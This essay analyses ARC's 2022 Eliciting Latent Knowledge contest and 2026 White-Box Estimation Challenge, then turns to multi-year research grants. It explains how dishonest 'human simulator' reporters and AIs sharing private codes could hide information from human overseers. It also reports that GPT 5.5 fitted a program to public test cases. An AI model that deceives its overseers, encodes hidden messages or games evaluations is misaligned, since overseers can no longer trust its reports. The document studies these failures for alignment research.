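ARC judged the entries in two batches. The first contained the 30 proposals, from 25 people, that arrived before 14 January. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in prizes for them. Sam Marks received $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an anonymous entrant called P received $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova received $5,000, and Hilton shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if he hadn't sat on ARC's board. The announcement mentions eight winners but names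 only seven who were paid, so that total may include Karnofsky.

The remaining 167 proposals came in the last month, more than five times as many as in the first batch. ARC sorted about 90% of all entries into families of proposals that fail for the same reason. It credits winners 29 times across six of these families, and 16 of those credits are in one family.

### Rewarding a reporter for being useful

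A perfect fake changes a direct translator's answers but not a human simulator's. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state.

But a reporter can also vary its answers at random. Suppose the footage doesn't show whether a guard is to the left or the right of the door. The reporter can treat some number in the predictor's state as a coin toss, answering "left" if it is odd and "right" if it is even, and do the same for every other detail the footage doesn't show. Its answers then vary widely, but they still describe only what a person would find believable. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries got an honourable mention.

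The largest group of winning proposals were meant to reward only useful variation in the reporter's answers. The designer gives the answers to a second AI as clues for some task and rewards the reporter when the second AI does well. The task is usually to guess the numbers inside the predictor, but in other versions the second AI forecasts later footage, or attacks or defends the sensors. An answer revealing that a thief has put a picture in front of the lens is a good clue, while random answers are poor ones, especially if the second AI has too little computing power to work out which coin tosses produced them.

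Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022), in *ELK contest submission*, proposed a predictor that could forecast the footage only by asking the reporter questions and using its answers. In situations beyond human understanding, a predictor that relies on a human simulator would make worse forecasts, so training should favour an honest reporter.

All these methods are vulnerable to the reporter and the second AI developing a private code. If there are eight ways to say that the diamond is there, the reporter's choice among them carries three bits of information, enough to distinguish eight possible states of the predictor. Twenty such answers carry 60 bits. The second AI can use this information about the predictor, while a person reading the answers learns only what a human simulator would say.

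A reporter can also pass coded messages to the second AI through its answers to questions that people can't answer. Suppose a guard who is out of shot is awake 90% of the time. Honest answers about the guard carry only about 0.47 bits each, because the second AI could usually have guessed them. A reporter that ignores the guard and uses "yes" and "no" as a code can send a full bit per answer, which gives the second AI about twice as much information as the truth would.

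Entries that failed in either of these ways got only an honourable mention. ARC thought these channels were "essentially always available", so the breaker didn't have to assume anything new.

The prize-winning entries blocked the simple codes. Many allowed only a few fixed answers, or stripped the answers down to their meaning. Many also checked that the answers were consistent, so that a reporter couldn't answer that the guard was awake and, two questions later, that nobody was on duty. To send a message, the reporter would have to find an entire believable world that encodes it, which might take an enormous amount of computation.

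The breaker can still win by supposing that some worlds make this easy. ARC's simplest example is the dark side of the moon, since a reporter can say anything about it without contradicting its answers about the vault. A designer can forbid irrelevant questions, but when tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering occurred. ARC called the breaker's supposition "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", and awarded prizes to the entries that forced the breaker to make it.

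ARC therefore distinguished between a failure that is possible in almost any situation and one that needs a situation with the right loose details. This follows its rule fairly closely. The published list of counterexamples didn't mention private codes, but ARC had warned entrants about models that do exactly what their training rewards, which includes using a private code. Entrants who stopped at the basic idea got at most $1,000, while those who anticipated the code and blocked its simple forms got at least $5,000. That difference seems reasonable because the contest was about anticipating the breaker.

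None of the winners had a complete solution. Krakovna and her colleagues wanted to penalise answers that were long, unpredictable or didn't sound human. When a reader asked how this would work, they agreed that it didn't deal with the harder counterexample. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* (2022) describes an entry in which an AI has to write its plans in ordinary language and read them back. Its author later suggested training several AIs separately and making them read each other's notes. Each would have its own code, so at first the notes would convey only their ordinary meaning. The author conceded that the codes would eventually converge.

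ARC could have stopped paying for this idea earlier by publishing the counterexample during the contest, as its rules allowed. Krasheninnikov was among the first batch of winners and is credited only in this family, so ARC probably knew the idea by mid-January. But it planned to release its summaries and counterexamples only after the closing date. The 15 credits in the family that could earn money cost ARC at least $75,000, which is a lot for variations on one idea but makes more sense given that ARC was looking for people to hire.

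### The other winning families

Marks's entry relied on continuity. For example, a robber might slide a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until the tenth is the first fast enough to fit between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator gives almost identical answers. A human simulator says that the diamond is gone on the ninth attempt and safe on the tenth. A designer could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state barely changes.

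The breaker supposes that the predictor stores what it knows as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the list but may make it describe a completely different world, so an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly too. Entrants might try to train the predictor to learn a smoother representation, but ARC didn't know whether one always exists. Small causes can also have abrupt effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. Marks was the only credited winner in this family, and his $20,000 was the most ARC paid for any entry.

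Six credits went to entries that limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read, since the two kinds of reporter need different parts of its calculation. ARC divided these entries by who decides what the reporter reads:

- If the reporter chooses, it will sometimes need fewer of the predictor's numbers to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true. The limit then favours the wrong reporter.
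- If the designer chooses a fixed part of the predictor, an honest reporter may not find the answer there. The predictor might store each fact wherever there was room when it noticed it.
- If chance chooses, a selection large enough to reveal the truth will usually be large enough for a human simulator too, as long as the human simulator needs far fewer numbers.

ARC's counterexample for the case where the reporter chooses was nearly the same as one in its original report, and ARC called it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such an entry deserved a prize. ARC rarely had to decide, because most entries had other ingredients that needed a more complicated counterexample.

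P, and the team of Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, won prizes for proposals that use compression. A separate model compresses the predictor's state into a short summary that can still be used to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, it should be difficult for a reporter to work out what a person would believe. But the compressing model could do the human simulation itself, by working out which worlds a person would find believable and storing only a short code for one of them. This would be an excellent summary because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people.

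ARC wasn't sure that a real model could do this, because the obvious method lists every possible world. It expected the best compression in practice to be honest in some places and to imitate people in others. The breaker therefore also had to assume that some shortcut keeps the computation small, and the entries won prizes.

Abram Demski's entry tested a reporter by changing the predictor's internal state. If the reporter answers that the door is shut, the designer looks for the smallest change to that state that makes the reporter answer that the door is open. The designer then reruns the later parts of the calculation and asks a person whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. They should if the reporter is reading the predictor's real beliefs, because changing its belief about the door should also change related beliefs.

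A dishonest reporter can pass this test by monitoring one small part of the predictor. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If that part has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a message such as "pretend the door is open" and predicts what a person would say in that case. Altering this part is easier than editing a real belief, so the search for the smallest change will find that alteration, and the reporter's answers will be perfectly consistent.

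Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won with another approach, which trains a series of slightly more capable predictors, each with its own reporter. The first predictor is simple enough that answering honestly is easiest for its reporter. Later reporters need only small updates to stay honest, which should be easier than switching to dishonesty. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are hopeful for a similar reason.

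This fails if a later predictor uses an entirely new way of forecasting. The new method may contribute only 1% of the forecast at first, but an honest reporter needs a complete translator for it from the beginning. If that translator is complicated enough, adding a human simulator for the new part will be easier than adding the translator. The reporter may then answer honestly about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

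Alongside the prizes, ARC discusses one more strategy, for which it names no winner. The predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons as people do, and can get that AI's help only by describing the situation in human terms. The predictor could describe the situation honestly, which seems the natural way to get useful help, or it could describe an imaginary room with a computer in the corner running whatever calculation it wants done. If the computer's output will decide what happens next, the helper has to do the calculation. The predictor can therefore get help with a description that has almost nothing to do with the vault.

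### Entries that fell short

Another family of entries received only honourable mentions. These tried to detect the description of how people think that a human simulator must contain in some form. In one, the designer deliberately trains a model of human beliefs and penalises the reporter if a detector can infer that model's internal state from the reporter's. The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are too scrambled for the detector to recognise.

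In the LessWrong discussion of the results, someone objected that the strongest known kind of scrambling takes an absurd amount of computation. By one published estimate, scrambling a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years. A member of ARC replied that scrambling multiplies the computation by a fixed factor, while the breaker can make the direct translator need as much more computation than the human simulator as they like. The objector accepted that this was enough under the contest's rules, but still expected the detector to win in practice. The member of ARC agreed that ordinary training could probably learn to read a scrambled reporter, but the proposals also needed this to be simpler than getting from a direct translator to a human simulator.

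Many other entries repeated ideas that ARC's original report had covered, such as adding sensors or giving people AI assistants. One reader of the results asked whether anyone had thought of putting a lava lamp and a clock in view of the camera, so that viewers could spot a looped video. That might catch a human thief, but ARC was interested in cases where nobody can prevent the AI from tampering with the sensors.

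Rewarding the reporter for being useful to a person instead of another AI makes the problem worse. People forecast best from answers that fit how they already think the world works, and a human simulator gives those answers. Other entrants suggested training many reporters and trusting the ones that agree. But if training favours human simulators, most of those that agree will be human simulators.

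### ARC's verdict on the contest

ARC wrote that the number and quality of the entries had surprised it, and that several contained ideas, tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the entries were more similar than it had expected.

This is only weak evidence that ARC had already found most of the promising directions, because every entrant started from the same long report, which described many partial ideas and recommended looking inside the model. Some of the winning ideas extend suggestions in the report. People who had never read it might have produced more varied ideas, but they probably wouldn't have known what ARC was asking for.

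In the results, ARC also acknowledged that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and probably made plenty of mistakes that it had no time to correct. It didn't explain how the standards had changed. ARC warned that failing to win a prize was not a reliable sign of an entry's value, since many interesting entries didn't meet the condition.

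Some entrants learned little about why they had lost. One, who posts as throwaway8238, got no substantive feedback and eventually decided to treat this as a weak signal at most, because ARC had so many entries to handle. The lack of feedback was still a shortcoming, since the contest was meant partly to teach.

The same entrant argued that four of the six winning families fail because nothing controls what an AI does with knowledge that people lack. Even a reporter limited to one yes-or-no answer could send information through how long it takes to reply. The entrant thought Demski's test might work if designers made assumptions about the structure of both the predictor and the reporter, and that training a series of reporters already assumes a lot about structure and training. The entrant concluded that nobody can solve the problem for an arbitrary AI, but that someone might solve it for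 an AI built in a known way. This resembles the earlier objection that no method can work for every possible model. ARC's version was less hopeless than the entrant suggested, because designers could inspect the predictor's internal state and shape the reporter's training. But the breaker could choose how the predictor organised its knowledge, which was much of the entrant's complaint.

### The dispute over a fifth proposal

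One entrant, apparently P, challenged ARC's treatment of the fifth of several proposals. Most reporters start from the predictor's state and produce an answer. This proposal works backwards. It trains a model to take a question and a possible answer and estimate what the predictor's state would look like if that answer were correct, with a penalty for using too much computation. To answer a new question, it gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest:

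*score = how likely the answer is beforehand × how likely the predictor's actual state is if the answer is correct*

Suppose the diamond is on its pedestal 90% of the time and a fake is there 10% of the time. If the predictor's observed state would occur in one of every 1,000 cases with a real diamond and one of every ten with a fake, the scores are 0.0009 for a real diamond and 0.01 for a fake, so the method reports a fake. P argued that training would favour an honest model because it can map the word "diamond" directly to the predictor's representation of a diamond. A dishonest model would first have to work out every situation in which a person might say "diamond", which takes extra computation.

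P thought ARC had given the proposal an honourable mention because a reporter could answer at random. An ARC judge, apparently Christiano, replied that ARC had placed it in the family of reporters that are useful to another AI. P answered that private codes didn't defeat the proposal either, because a model that hid messages in its estimates would make worse estimates. The judge then reread the proposal and admitted he had misremembered it.

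He suggested a new way the method could fail. The model could predict what a person would picture on hearing the answer, then fill in the rest of the predictor's state at random. P replied that random guesses would do terribly in training, since the aim is to estimate that state. The judge still thought the description left out details that could completely change the result. Another reader worried that the model would learn to link the word "diamond" both to a real diamond and to a picture of one, and would have no basis for choosing between them when they disagreed.

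P probably lost little money, because ARC's rules gave each person roughly what their best entry had earned, and P had already won $10,000. Someone with only one entry could lose thousands of dollars if a judge misunderstood it. Even a fairly precise winning condition depends on the judge understanding the entry. ARC could have sent each entrant a sentence or two on why their proposal failed, and allowed one reply before announcing the results. At ten minutes each, 197 messages would have taken about 33 hours, plus the time to read the replies. That would have been a lot of work for a two-person organisation, but a larger funder could manage it.

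ARC also seems to have been flexible about credit for ideas. David Dalrymple, the early winner who wanted to share his prize with Viteri, believed that ARC had transferred Viteri's share, $1,250 of the $5,000. Viteri then won $10,000 in the first batch for a proposal of his own. A funder could make such transfers easier by asking winners to name anyone whose public comments had helped them.

### What entrants earned

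| Entries received | Proposals | Paid | Average per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14 January | 30 | $70,000 | $2,333 |
| From 14 January | 167 | $204,000 | $1,222 |
| Whole contest | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 |

The second batch's figures are the total minus the first batch. The average fell by almost half between the batches, and the first batch's average would be even higher with Karnofsky's $15,000 included. Early entrants may have been better prepared, or the change in standards may have hurt later ones.

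In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), Karnofsky urged readers to enter, and he later estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest in total. If that was typical, proposals earned an average of $46 to $70 an hour. The average prize, about $7,800, works out at $260 to $390 an hour, but 141 proposals earned nothing.

Karnofsky was an unusual entrant. He had almost no formal technical education and had never written his own machine learning code, but he had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety, including with Christiano, and he got feedback from ARC on a batch of rough ideas. After 10 to 15 hours, he didn't think he was on course to win anything. His final proposals would have earned him $500 to $750 an hour, but he didn't consider them substantial progress on alignment. He had mainly wanted to understand the problem, and he felt he now understood ARC's report well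 enough to nitpick it.

People already working on alignment could probably enter much faster than newcomers. Someone at ARC expected many of them to come up with a proposal in under an hour, and thought that a technically trained newcomer who managed a decent one in about 30 hours might be a good fit for the field. One experienced researcher took about five hours to get to know the report and another hour to produce a proposal and a counterexample to it, though Christiano had to clarify the idea afterwards. A $5,000 prize for those six hours would be more than $800 an hour. The contest therefore probably paid experienced winners the most per hour, even though it was partly meant to bring in newcomers.

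Cotra, who had helped to write the report but didn't work at ARC, guessed that with the report in hand she would have had about a 50% chance of winning $5,000 after 20 hours. That is an expected $125 an hour, not counting larger prizes. Only 16% of proposals won a prize, so with the average prize, 20 hours of work had an expected return of about $63 an hour, or slightly more counting honourable mentions. This is still more than the salary grant's $50 an hour in the earlier example, but with a far greater chance of earning nothing.

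At 20 to 30 hours each, the 197 proposals would have taken 3,900 to 5,900 hours, or roughly two to three years of one person's working time. The actual total may be lower, because some people sent several proposals and had to read the report only once. Much of the time went on learning the problem. One commenter under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* had spent many hours on ideas that seemed to lead nowhere, but had learned some basics of modern machine learning.

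## Scoring entries by computer: ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026

ARC judged its 2022 entries by hand and misread at least one of them. In its 2026 contest, a computer does most of the judging. Entrants to the White-Box Estimation Challenge submit a program, and a grader runs it on neural networks and measures how far its answers are from the truth, so nobody has to decide whether a counterexample is new or an essay is promising. The organisers still have to choose what to measure, and a low error is useful to ARC only if it reflects the kind of progress ARC wants.

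### From eliciting knowledge to estimating averages

By 2025 ARC had moved from asking how to make an AI report what it knows to asking how often it would do something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) begins with a detector that labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average label is the probability of a catastrophic output, and developers could train the model to lower that probability.

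The usual way to estimate an average is to run the model on many random inputs. But if the model fails on one input in a million, a test with 65,000 inputs has about a 6% chance of including any failures. ARC also worries that a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by situations staged to tempt it. So it wants to calculate the probability of failure from the model's weights, as one can calculate the chance of a double six without rolling dice. ARC calls such methods mechanistic. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can always estimate an average at least as well as random sampling.

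As with ELK, the aim is to learn something from a model's internals that its behaviour may not show. The new question suits a contest much better, because its answer is an average, which anyone with enough computing power can check. Neyman and colleagues attribute ARC's unusually fast progress in 2025 mostly to this more concrete goal. The question also suits AI agents, because they can get a score for every attempt. ARC ran the contest partly to find out how far language models could get this way.

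### The task and the sampling baseline

The contest uses multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The organisers choose the weights at random, and the inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. An entrant's program receives the weights and has to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The grader averages the squared errors.

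In the first layer, a neuron's average output is easy to calculate without running the network. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Its weighted sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Replacing negative values with zero gives an average of 5 ÷ √(2π), or about 2. In later layers, the incoming values no longer follow a bell curve and are related to each other, so the calculation must be approximate. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, carries a statistical summary of the neurons' values from layer to layer. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the method beats sampling on wide networks, but it breaks down as networks get deeper.

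The obvious rival is a program that runs the network on as many random inputs as it can afford. In the warm-up round, the networks had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, and each program could use 6.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per network:

*8 layers × 256 × 256 weights × 2 operations = 1,048,576 operations per run*

*6.8 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 65,000 runs*

The factor of 2 is there because each weight needs a multiplication and an addition. AIcrowd's *flop counting model* originally counted the pair as one operation, and the budget was then 3.4 × 10¹⁰, enough for the same 65,000 runs.

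A sampler's expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by the number of runs, so cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many runs. In Phase 1, the variance was about 0.04, which implies an error of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ after 65,000 runs. The organisers' sampler had an error of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

The grader also gives programs credit for using less than the full budget, by multiplying their error by the share of the budget they use. In Phase 1 this multiplier could fall as low as a tenth. A plain sampler gains nothing from using only a tenth of the budget, or 6,500 runs, because its error is then ten times as large and its score stays the same.

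### Phases and prizes

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Plain samples this buys | 65,000 | 65,000 | 65,500 |
| Prizes for the lowest scores | None | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Prize for an algorithmic idea | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

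These prizes total $150,000. AIcrowd also offered $500 to $5,000 each for contributions such as useful feedback. Phase 1 opened on 18 June. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, four weeks later than first planned.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards the prizes for ideas at its own discretion. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the money goes to the method that most improves understanding of how to estimate a random network's output from its weights. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, careful optimisation for speed, and indecipherable code from language models. All of these can improve a program's score, so they can still help win the score prizes, which make up 80% of the money and reward what the grader can measure.

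ARC did not ban sampling. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so a ban would have required somebody to decide which programs were really sampling. ARC also says it ultimately wants whichever method performs best, and it strongly expected that to be a mechanistic one.

### What Phase 1 rewarded

AIcrowd doesn't appear to have announced the winners of either phase by early December 2026, although one entrant had expected them on 15 November. The best evidence so far is the public Phase 1 leaderboard and entrants' write-ups of their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1*, compiled by a participant with help from a language model, covers more than 20 write-ups. Most of the measurements are the entrants' own, and they sometimes conflict. For example, two teams put the value of the same refinement at 19% and 0.9%.

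| Entry | Score, with plain sampling at 100 |
|---|---|
| Two entries that the organisers removed | 0.01 and 0.2 |
| Best remaining entry, method unpublished | 3 |
| Team Puffi's entry built for score | 14 |
| Nygaard's entry | 24 |
| Plain sampling | 100 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | 256 |

Most of the best documented entries improved on plain sampling by choosing their inputs more carefully. In these networks, doubling every input doubles every output, so a program can calculate the effect of an input's length exactly and only has to sample its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with the same set of 66,048, which a known mathematical construction spaces very evenly. Running the whole network on all of them would slightly exceed the budget, but teams reduced the computation to about half the budget by skipping neurons that stay at zero and multiplying matrices more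 efficiently. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (Nygaard, 2026) reports that this approach scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

One entrant, Kellen Heraty, proved that this approach leaves little room for improvement. In an idealised version of the problem, no fixed set of up to 66,048 inputs with positive weights can improve on the construction by more than about 0.02%. However, the result concerns the limits of sampling, a method ARC had hoped to get away from.

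According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, so the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's. An experiment described in the census suggests the change was sensible. One entrant compared a basic mechanistic method with plain sampling, using the same amount of compute for each. They performed about equally well on networks of Phase 1's size, with 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the mechanistic method stayed ahead until the network had at least 48 layers, and Phase 2's networks have 16.

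But beating a plain sampler that uses the same amount of compute is easier than winning the contest. A sampler can use the rest of the compute budget to improve its estimate, while the basic mechanistic method soon stops improving. The best entrants also don't use plain sampling. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up of an early Phase 2 entry, describes a program that gives a mechanistic estimate three-quarters of the weight and sampling one quarter.

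Changing the networks was fair, since the organisers announced the change before Phase 2 began. But they had to adjust the problem to make the score favour the work they wanted, and the $40,000 in Phase 1 score prizes will probably go mainly to people who improved sampling. A funder could spend less to learn what a scoring rule rewards by offering only small prizes at first.

Team Puffi responded to the two kinds of prize by entering twice. In *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, they explain that they wanted to try something mechanistic even though it scored badly, and that they submitted a separate program in case that one finished near the top. The mechanistic entry's score was about 18 times worse than the separate program's. Some mechanistic work did help the separate program, which partly calculated what the average should be at the ninth layer, compared this with its sample, and used the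 difference to correct its final answer. This reduced the error by 17.6%.

ARC could also miss useful research by looking mainly at the best scores. An entrant who posts as trim_qewas finished around the middle of the table but tested how good mechanistic methods could become. They replaced part of a program's internal calculation with the true values, obtained by very heavy sampling, and measured how much the final answer improved. Even a program given every layer's true averages, variances and correlations would have come only about fifth. A method based on those quantities alone therefore won't be enough at this size, which rules out many programs before anyone writes them. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC planned to review roughly the top ten entries for the idea prize, possibly more. It would do better to read every serious write-up, because there are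 only a few dozen.

A computer-scored contest has a clear advantage over a panel when two entries are close. Luck affects these scores too. In one experiment, rotating the same set of inputs changed the error on a single network by a factor of three to five. But AIcrowd can generate more networks until it is clear which program is better, whereas more discussion barely helped the experts in *TASTE* agree.

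### Protecting the operation counter

The budget is a weak limit if programs can do work that the grader doesn't count. ARC warned at the launch that its counter was "definitely hackable", for instance by changing the running total in the computer's memory. It made entrants responsible for not hacking the counter.

One loophole looked like an ordinary function call. For arrays of a very unusual shape, the counter included a calculation's multiplications but not its additions, so a program could use roughly twice as many samples. The entrant who reported this had used it in a program that reached 11th place on the public leaderboard, but said openly that the result was invalid and didn't select it for the final ranking. Another entrant had searched the standard functions for counting errors and found none, because this one appeared only with such arrays.

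The two best scores on the leaderboard had errors of a few billionths, and no published method came close. A plain sampler would need about 20 million runs to reach an error of two billionths, more than 300 times what the budget allows. The organisers removed both entries when they rescored Phase 1, and one of the two entrants then reappeared in the middle of the table. The census found no public explanation, so it isn't clear whether these programs exploited the counter, picked up information about the reference answers, or broke another rule.

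In Phase 1, programs could use outside software, and the grader converted that software's running time into operations at a deliberately unfavorable rate. In Phase 2, programs had to do all their arithmetic through the official counter. AIcrowd banned compiled code, parallel threads and any computing done while a counted operation was running. Programs got 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping, and using that time for real calculations could lead to disqualification. Automated checks flag suspicious programs, and a person reviews unresolved cases. AIcrowd also cut the daily limit from 50 submissions per team to 10.

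Another danger is that a program does well only on the networks used for the public leaderboard, so the final ranking uses new networks that no entrant has seen. The new networks also matter for honest entrants, because the 50 public networks seem to have been easier than average.

These measures replaced much of the work of judging with the work of maintaining the counter. The organisers revised it several times, rescored old entries and answered questions about how heavily it should weight individual operations. ARC's researchers had never run a contest like this and relied on AIcrowd for much of it. Automatic scoring may not be cheap for a funder without such a partner. Asking entrants to report errors in the weights, and making those reports eligible for small prizes, was probably worth the money.

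### Programs written by AI and methods kept secret

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked, and many did. Bulzan's *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801* describes a program that scored nearly six times better than plain sampling. According to the census, Bulzan used billions of tokens of model output and wrote, "I have not touched one line in Visual Studio Code throughout this competition". Bulzan also warned that models left to work in a loop get stuck making small improvements, and suspected that many teams arrived at similar methods partly because they used similar models.

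ARC wasn't sure it could learn general lessons from such entries. One that listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author shows why. Its design centred on a learned component that had taken roughly 90 experiments to develop. When the entrant removed this component, the predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure. The component had used 61% of the program's counted operations, so deleting it would have improved the score by a factor of 1.3. A judge who read only the design would have credited the entry's performance to a component that barely affected its predictions.

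In another case, GPT 5.5 fitted a program to the public test cases, and the entrant discovered this by having a second model check the work. ARC's guidelines ask entrants to disclose how they used language models and to label any explanation they haven't checked as a guess. ARC may skip entries that make dubious claims with too much confidence. This rule is reasonable, but a judge could enforce it better by asking entrants to remove each part they call important and report how the score changes, which is the test that exposed the useless component.

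Most entrants published nothing. One participant reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. These came from far fewer teams, since each team could submit up to 50 programs a day. Prizes tend to encourage such secrecy, and even some of the people who published write-ups left parts out. The best remaining Phase 1 entry scored about five times better than Team Puffi's, and its author had not explained how when this review appeared.

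Entrants did benefit when others shared their work. One participant combined another team's published way of skipping inactive neurons with carefully spaced inputs and beat that team's original score by about 20%. Other entrants used large sets of pre-computed answers that a competitor released during the contest.

Prize winners have to release their code under an open-source licence or give up the money, so ARC should eventually learn how the best programs work. But Phase 2 began while the organisers were still rechecking Phase 1, so entrants started it without seeing the winning code. Publishing that code between phases would have delayed Phase 2 but let everyone build on the best methods. If the code isn't published first, a second phase mostly gives teams another chance to use their own secret methods.

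### Random networks and the harder problem

Even a perfect score would be evidence only about networks with random weights. Nobody deploys these, and they don't have goals or hide anything. Hilton compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network has random weights before training. The next step is to show that if an estimator works at one point in training, it can be updated to work slightly later. Hilton expects this to be much harder.

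*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how this might work. Developers would watch a model during training, identify structure as it appeared, and give that information to the estimator. The estimator would then predict how often the finished model would fail catastrophically, and the developers would train the model to reduce the predicted failure rate. If ARC can't make good estimates for a random network, this plan can't get past its first stage. That is a good reason to work on random networks, but success with them would be little evidence that the later stages are possible.

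Randomness also makes some calculations easier. When a neuron adds up hundreds of unrelated values, the total tends to follow a bell curve, so a short statistical summary captures most of what matters. But training can create neurons that respond to one rare combination of inputs or cancel each other out almost exactly. A summary that leaves out these details might give an accurate average for ordinary behaviour but miss a rare input that causes a disaster.

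ARC still has a long way to go in understanding even small trained networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that ARC failed to do the same for one with 432 despite substantial effort. The random networks in Phase 2 have 16.8 million parameters. The comparison isn't direct, because estimating an average takes less than a full understanding, but 432 parameters is very small for a neural network.

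Squared error would also be a poor measure for rare disasters. Suppose a model fails once in a million inputs. A program that always estimates the failure rate as zero would have a squared error of 10⁻¹², about 15 times lower than the expected squared error of a sampler with 65,000 runs, so it would win the contest despite being useless for safety. This doesn't affect the present contest, which uses averages of ordinary outputs. But a future contest on catastrophic behaviour would need a different score, such as one that penalises estimates that are wrong by a large factor.

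Funders who find ARC's plan plausible can reasonably see the challenge as paying for progress on the first part of a hard alignment problem, while those who don't will see it mainly as a contest in numerical methods. The scores can't show which view is right, because both groups would expect better algorithms to lower them.

ARC has since learned more about the risks of choosing an exact goal. It had hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a test a computer could run. As a random sampler takes more samples, its squared error falls in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic method could always do slightly better, enough to keep the sum of its squared errors finite. If so, researchers or AI systems could search for methods that passed this test.

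Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample just as ARC was about to release its work. ARC checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The counterexample disproves one form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false, but it does not disprove the matching sampling principle. Even without the counterexample, passing the test wouldn't have proved that a method was mechanistic, because carefully spaced sampling often passes too. Sampling of this kind also did well in Phase 1 of the contest.

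ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues call this "a strategic mistake, even ex ante", mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC now puts more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. A prize for settling the conjecture would have been easy to judge, since Lean could check the answer, but by late 2026 someone might have won it by doing little more than giving the problem to a strong enough model.

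## Multi-year grants for theory

The conceptual work that ARC now emphasises has no score, and no computer can check it. It may also take years. A funder who wants such work usually has to pay before seeing any of it, and the grant's terms affect which problems a researcher will risk taking on.

### What a longer grant changes

Suppose a theorist wants to spend three years on a hard problem and has an 80% chance of having enough to show at each review. On six-month grants, she has to pass five reviews, so her chance of being funded for all three years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A single three-year grant removes those reviews, along with the temptation to improve her odds by adding an easy experiment that would yield a paper before the next deadline.

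A long grant isn't enough to get a researcher to try an ambitious approach if she expects the funder to drop her for failing. Suppose an ambitious approach has a 10% chance of working and a modest one has a 90% chance. If only success leads to another grant, the modest approach is the safer career choice, even if the ambitious result would be worth fifty times as much. A funder who wants her to try the ambitious approach has to judge a failure by whether the attempt was sensible and what it ruled out.

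A researcher can't list the results of three years of theory in advance, so the funder has to rely on her record and on how well she explains the problem. This favours established researchers. Prizes suit unknown researchers better, provided they can afford to do the work first.

Long grants also reduce the funder's flexibility. A funder with enough money for 30 years of one person's work could instead support ten people for three years each, or try 30 people for six months and keep the best six for another two and a half years. The second plan is better if the funder can tell who is good after six months, but on a hard problem it may mostly select people who chose quick projects.

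### The Howard Hughes study

The best evidence on long grants comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, studied scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity. The institute funds people instead of projects, reviews them every five years, and phases out funding over two years for those it doesn't renew. The usual alternative, an R01 grant from the US National Institutes of Health, pays for a specified project, typically for three to five years.

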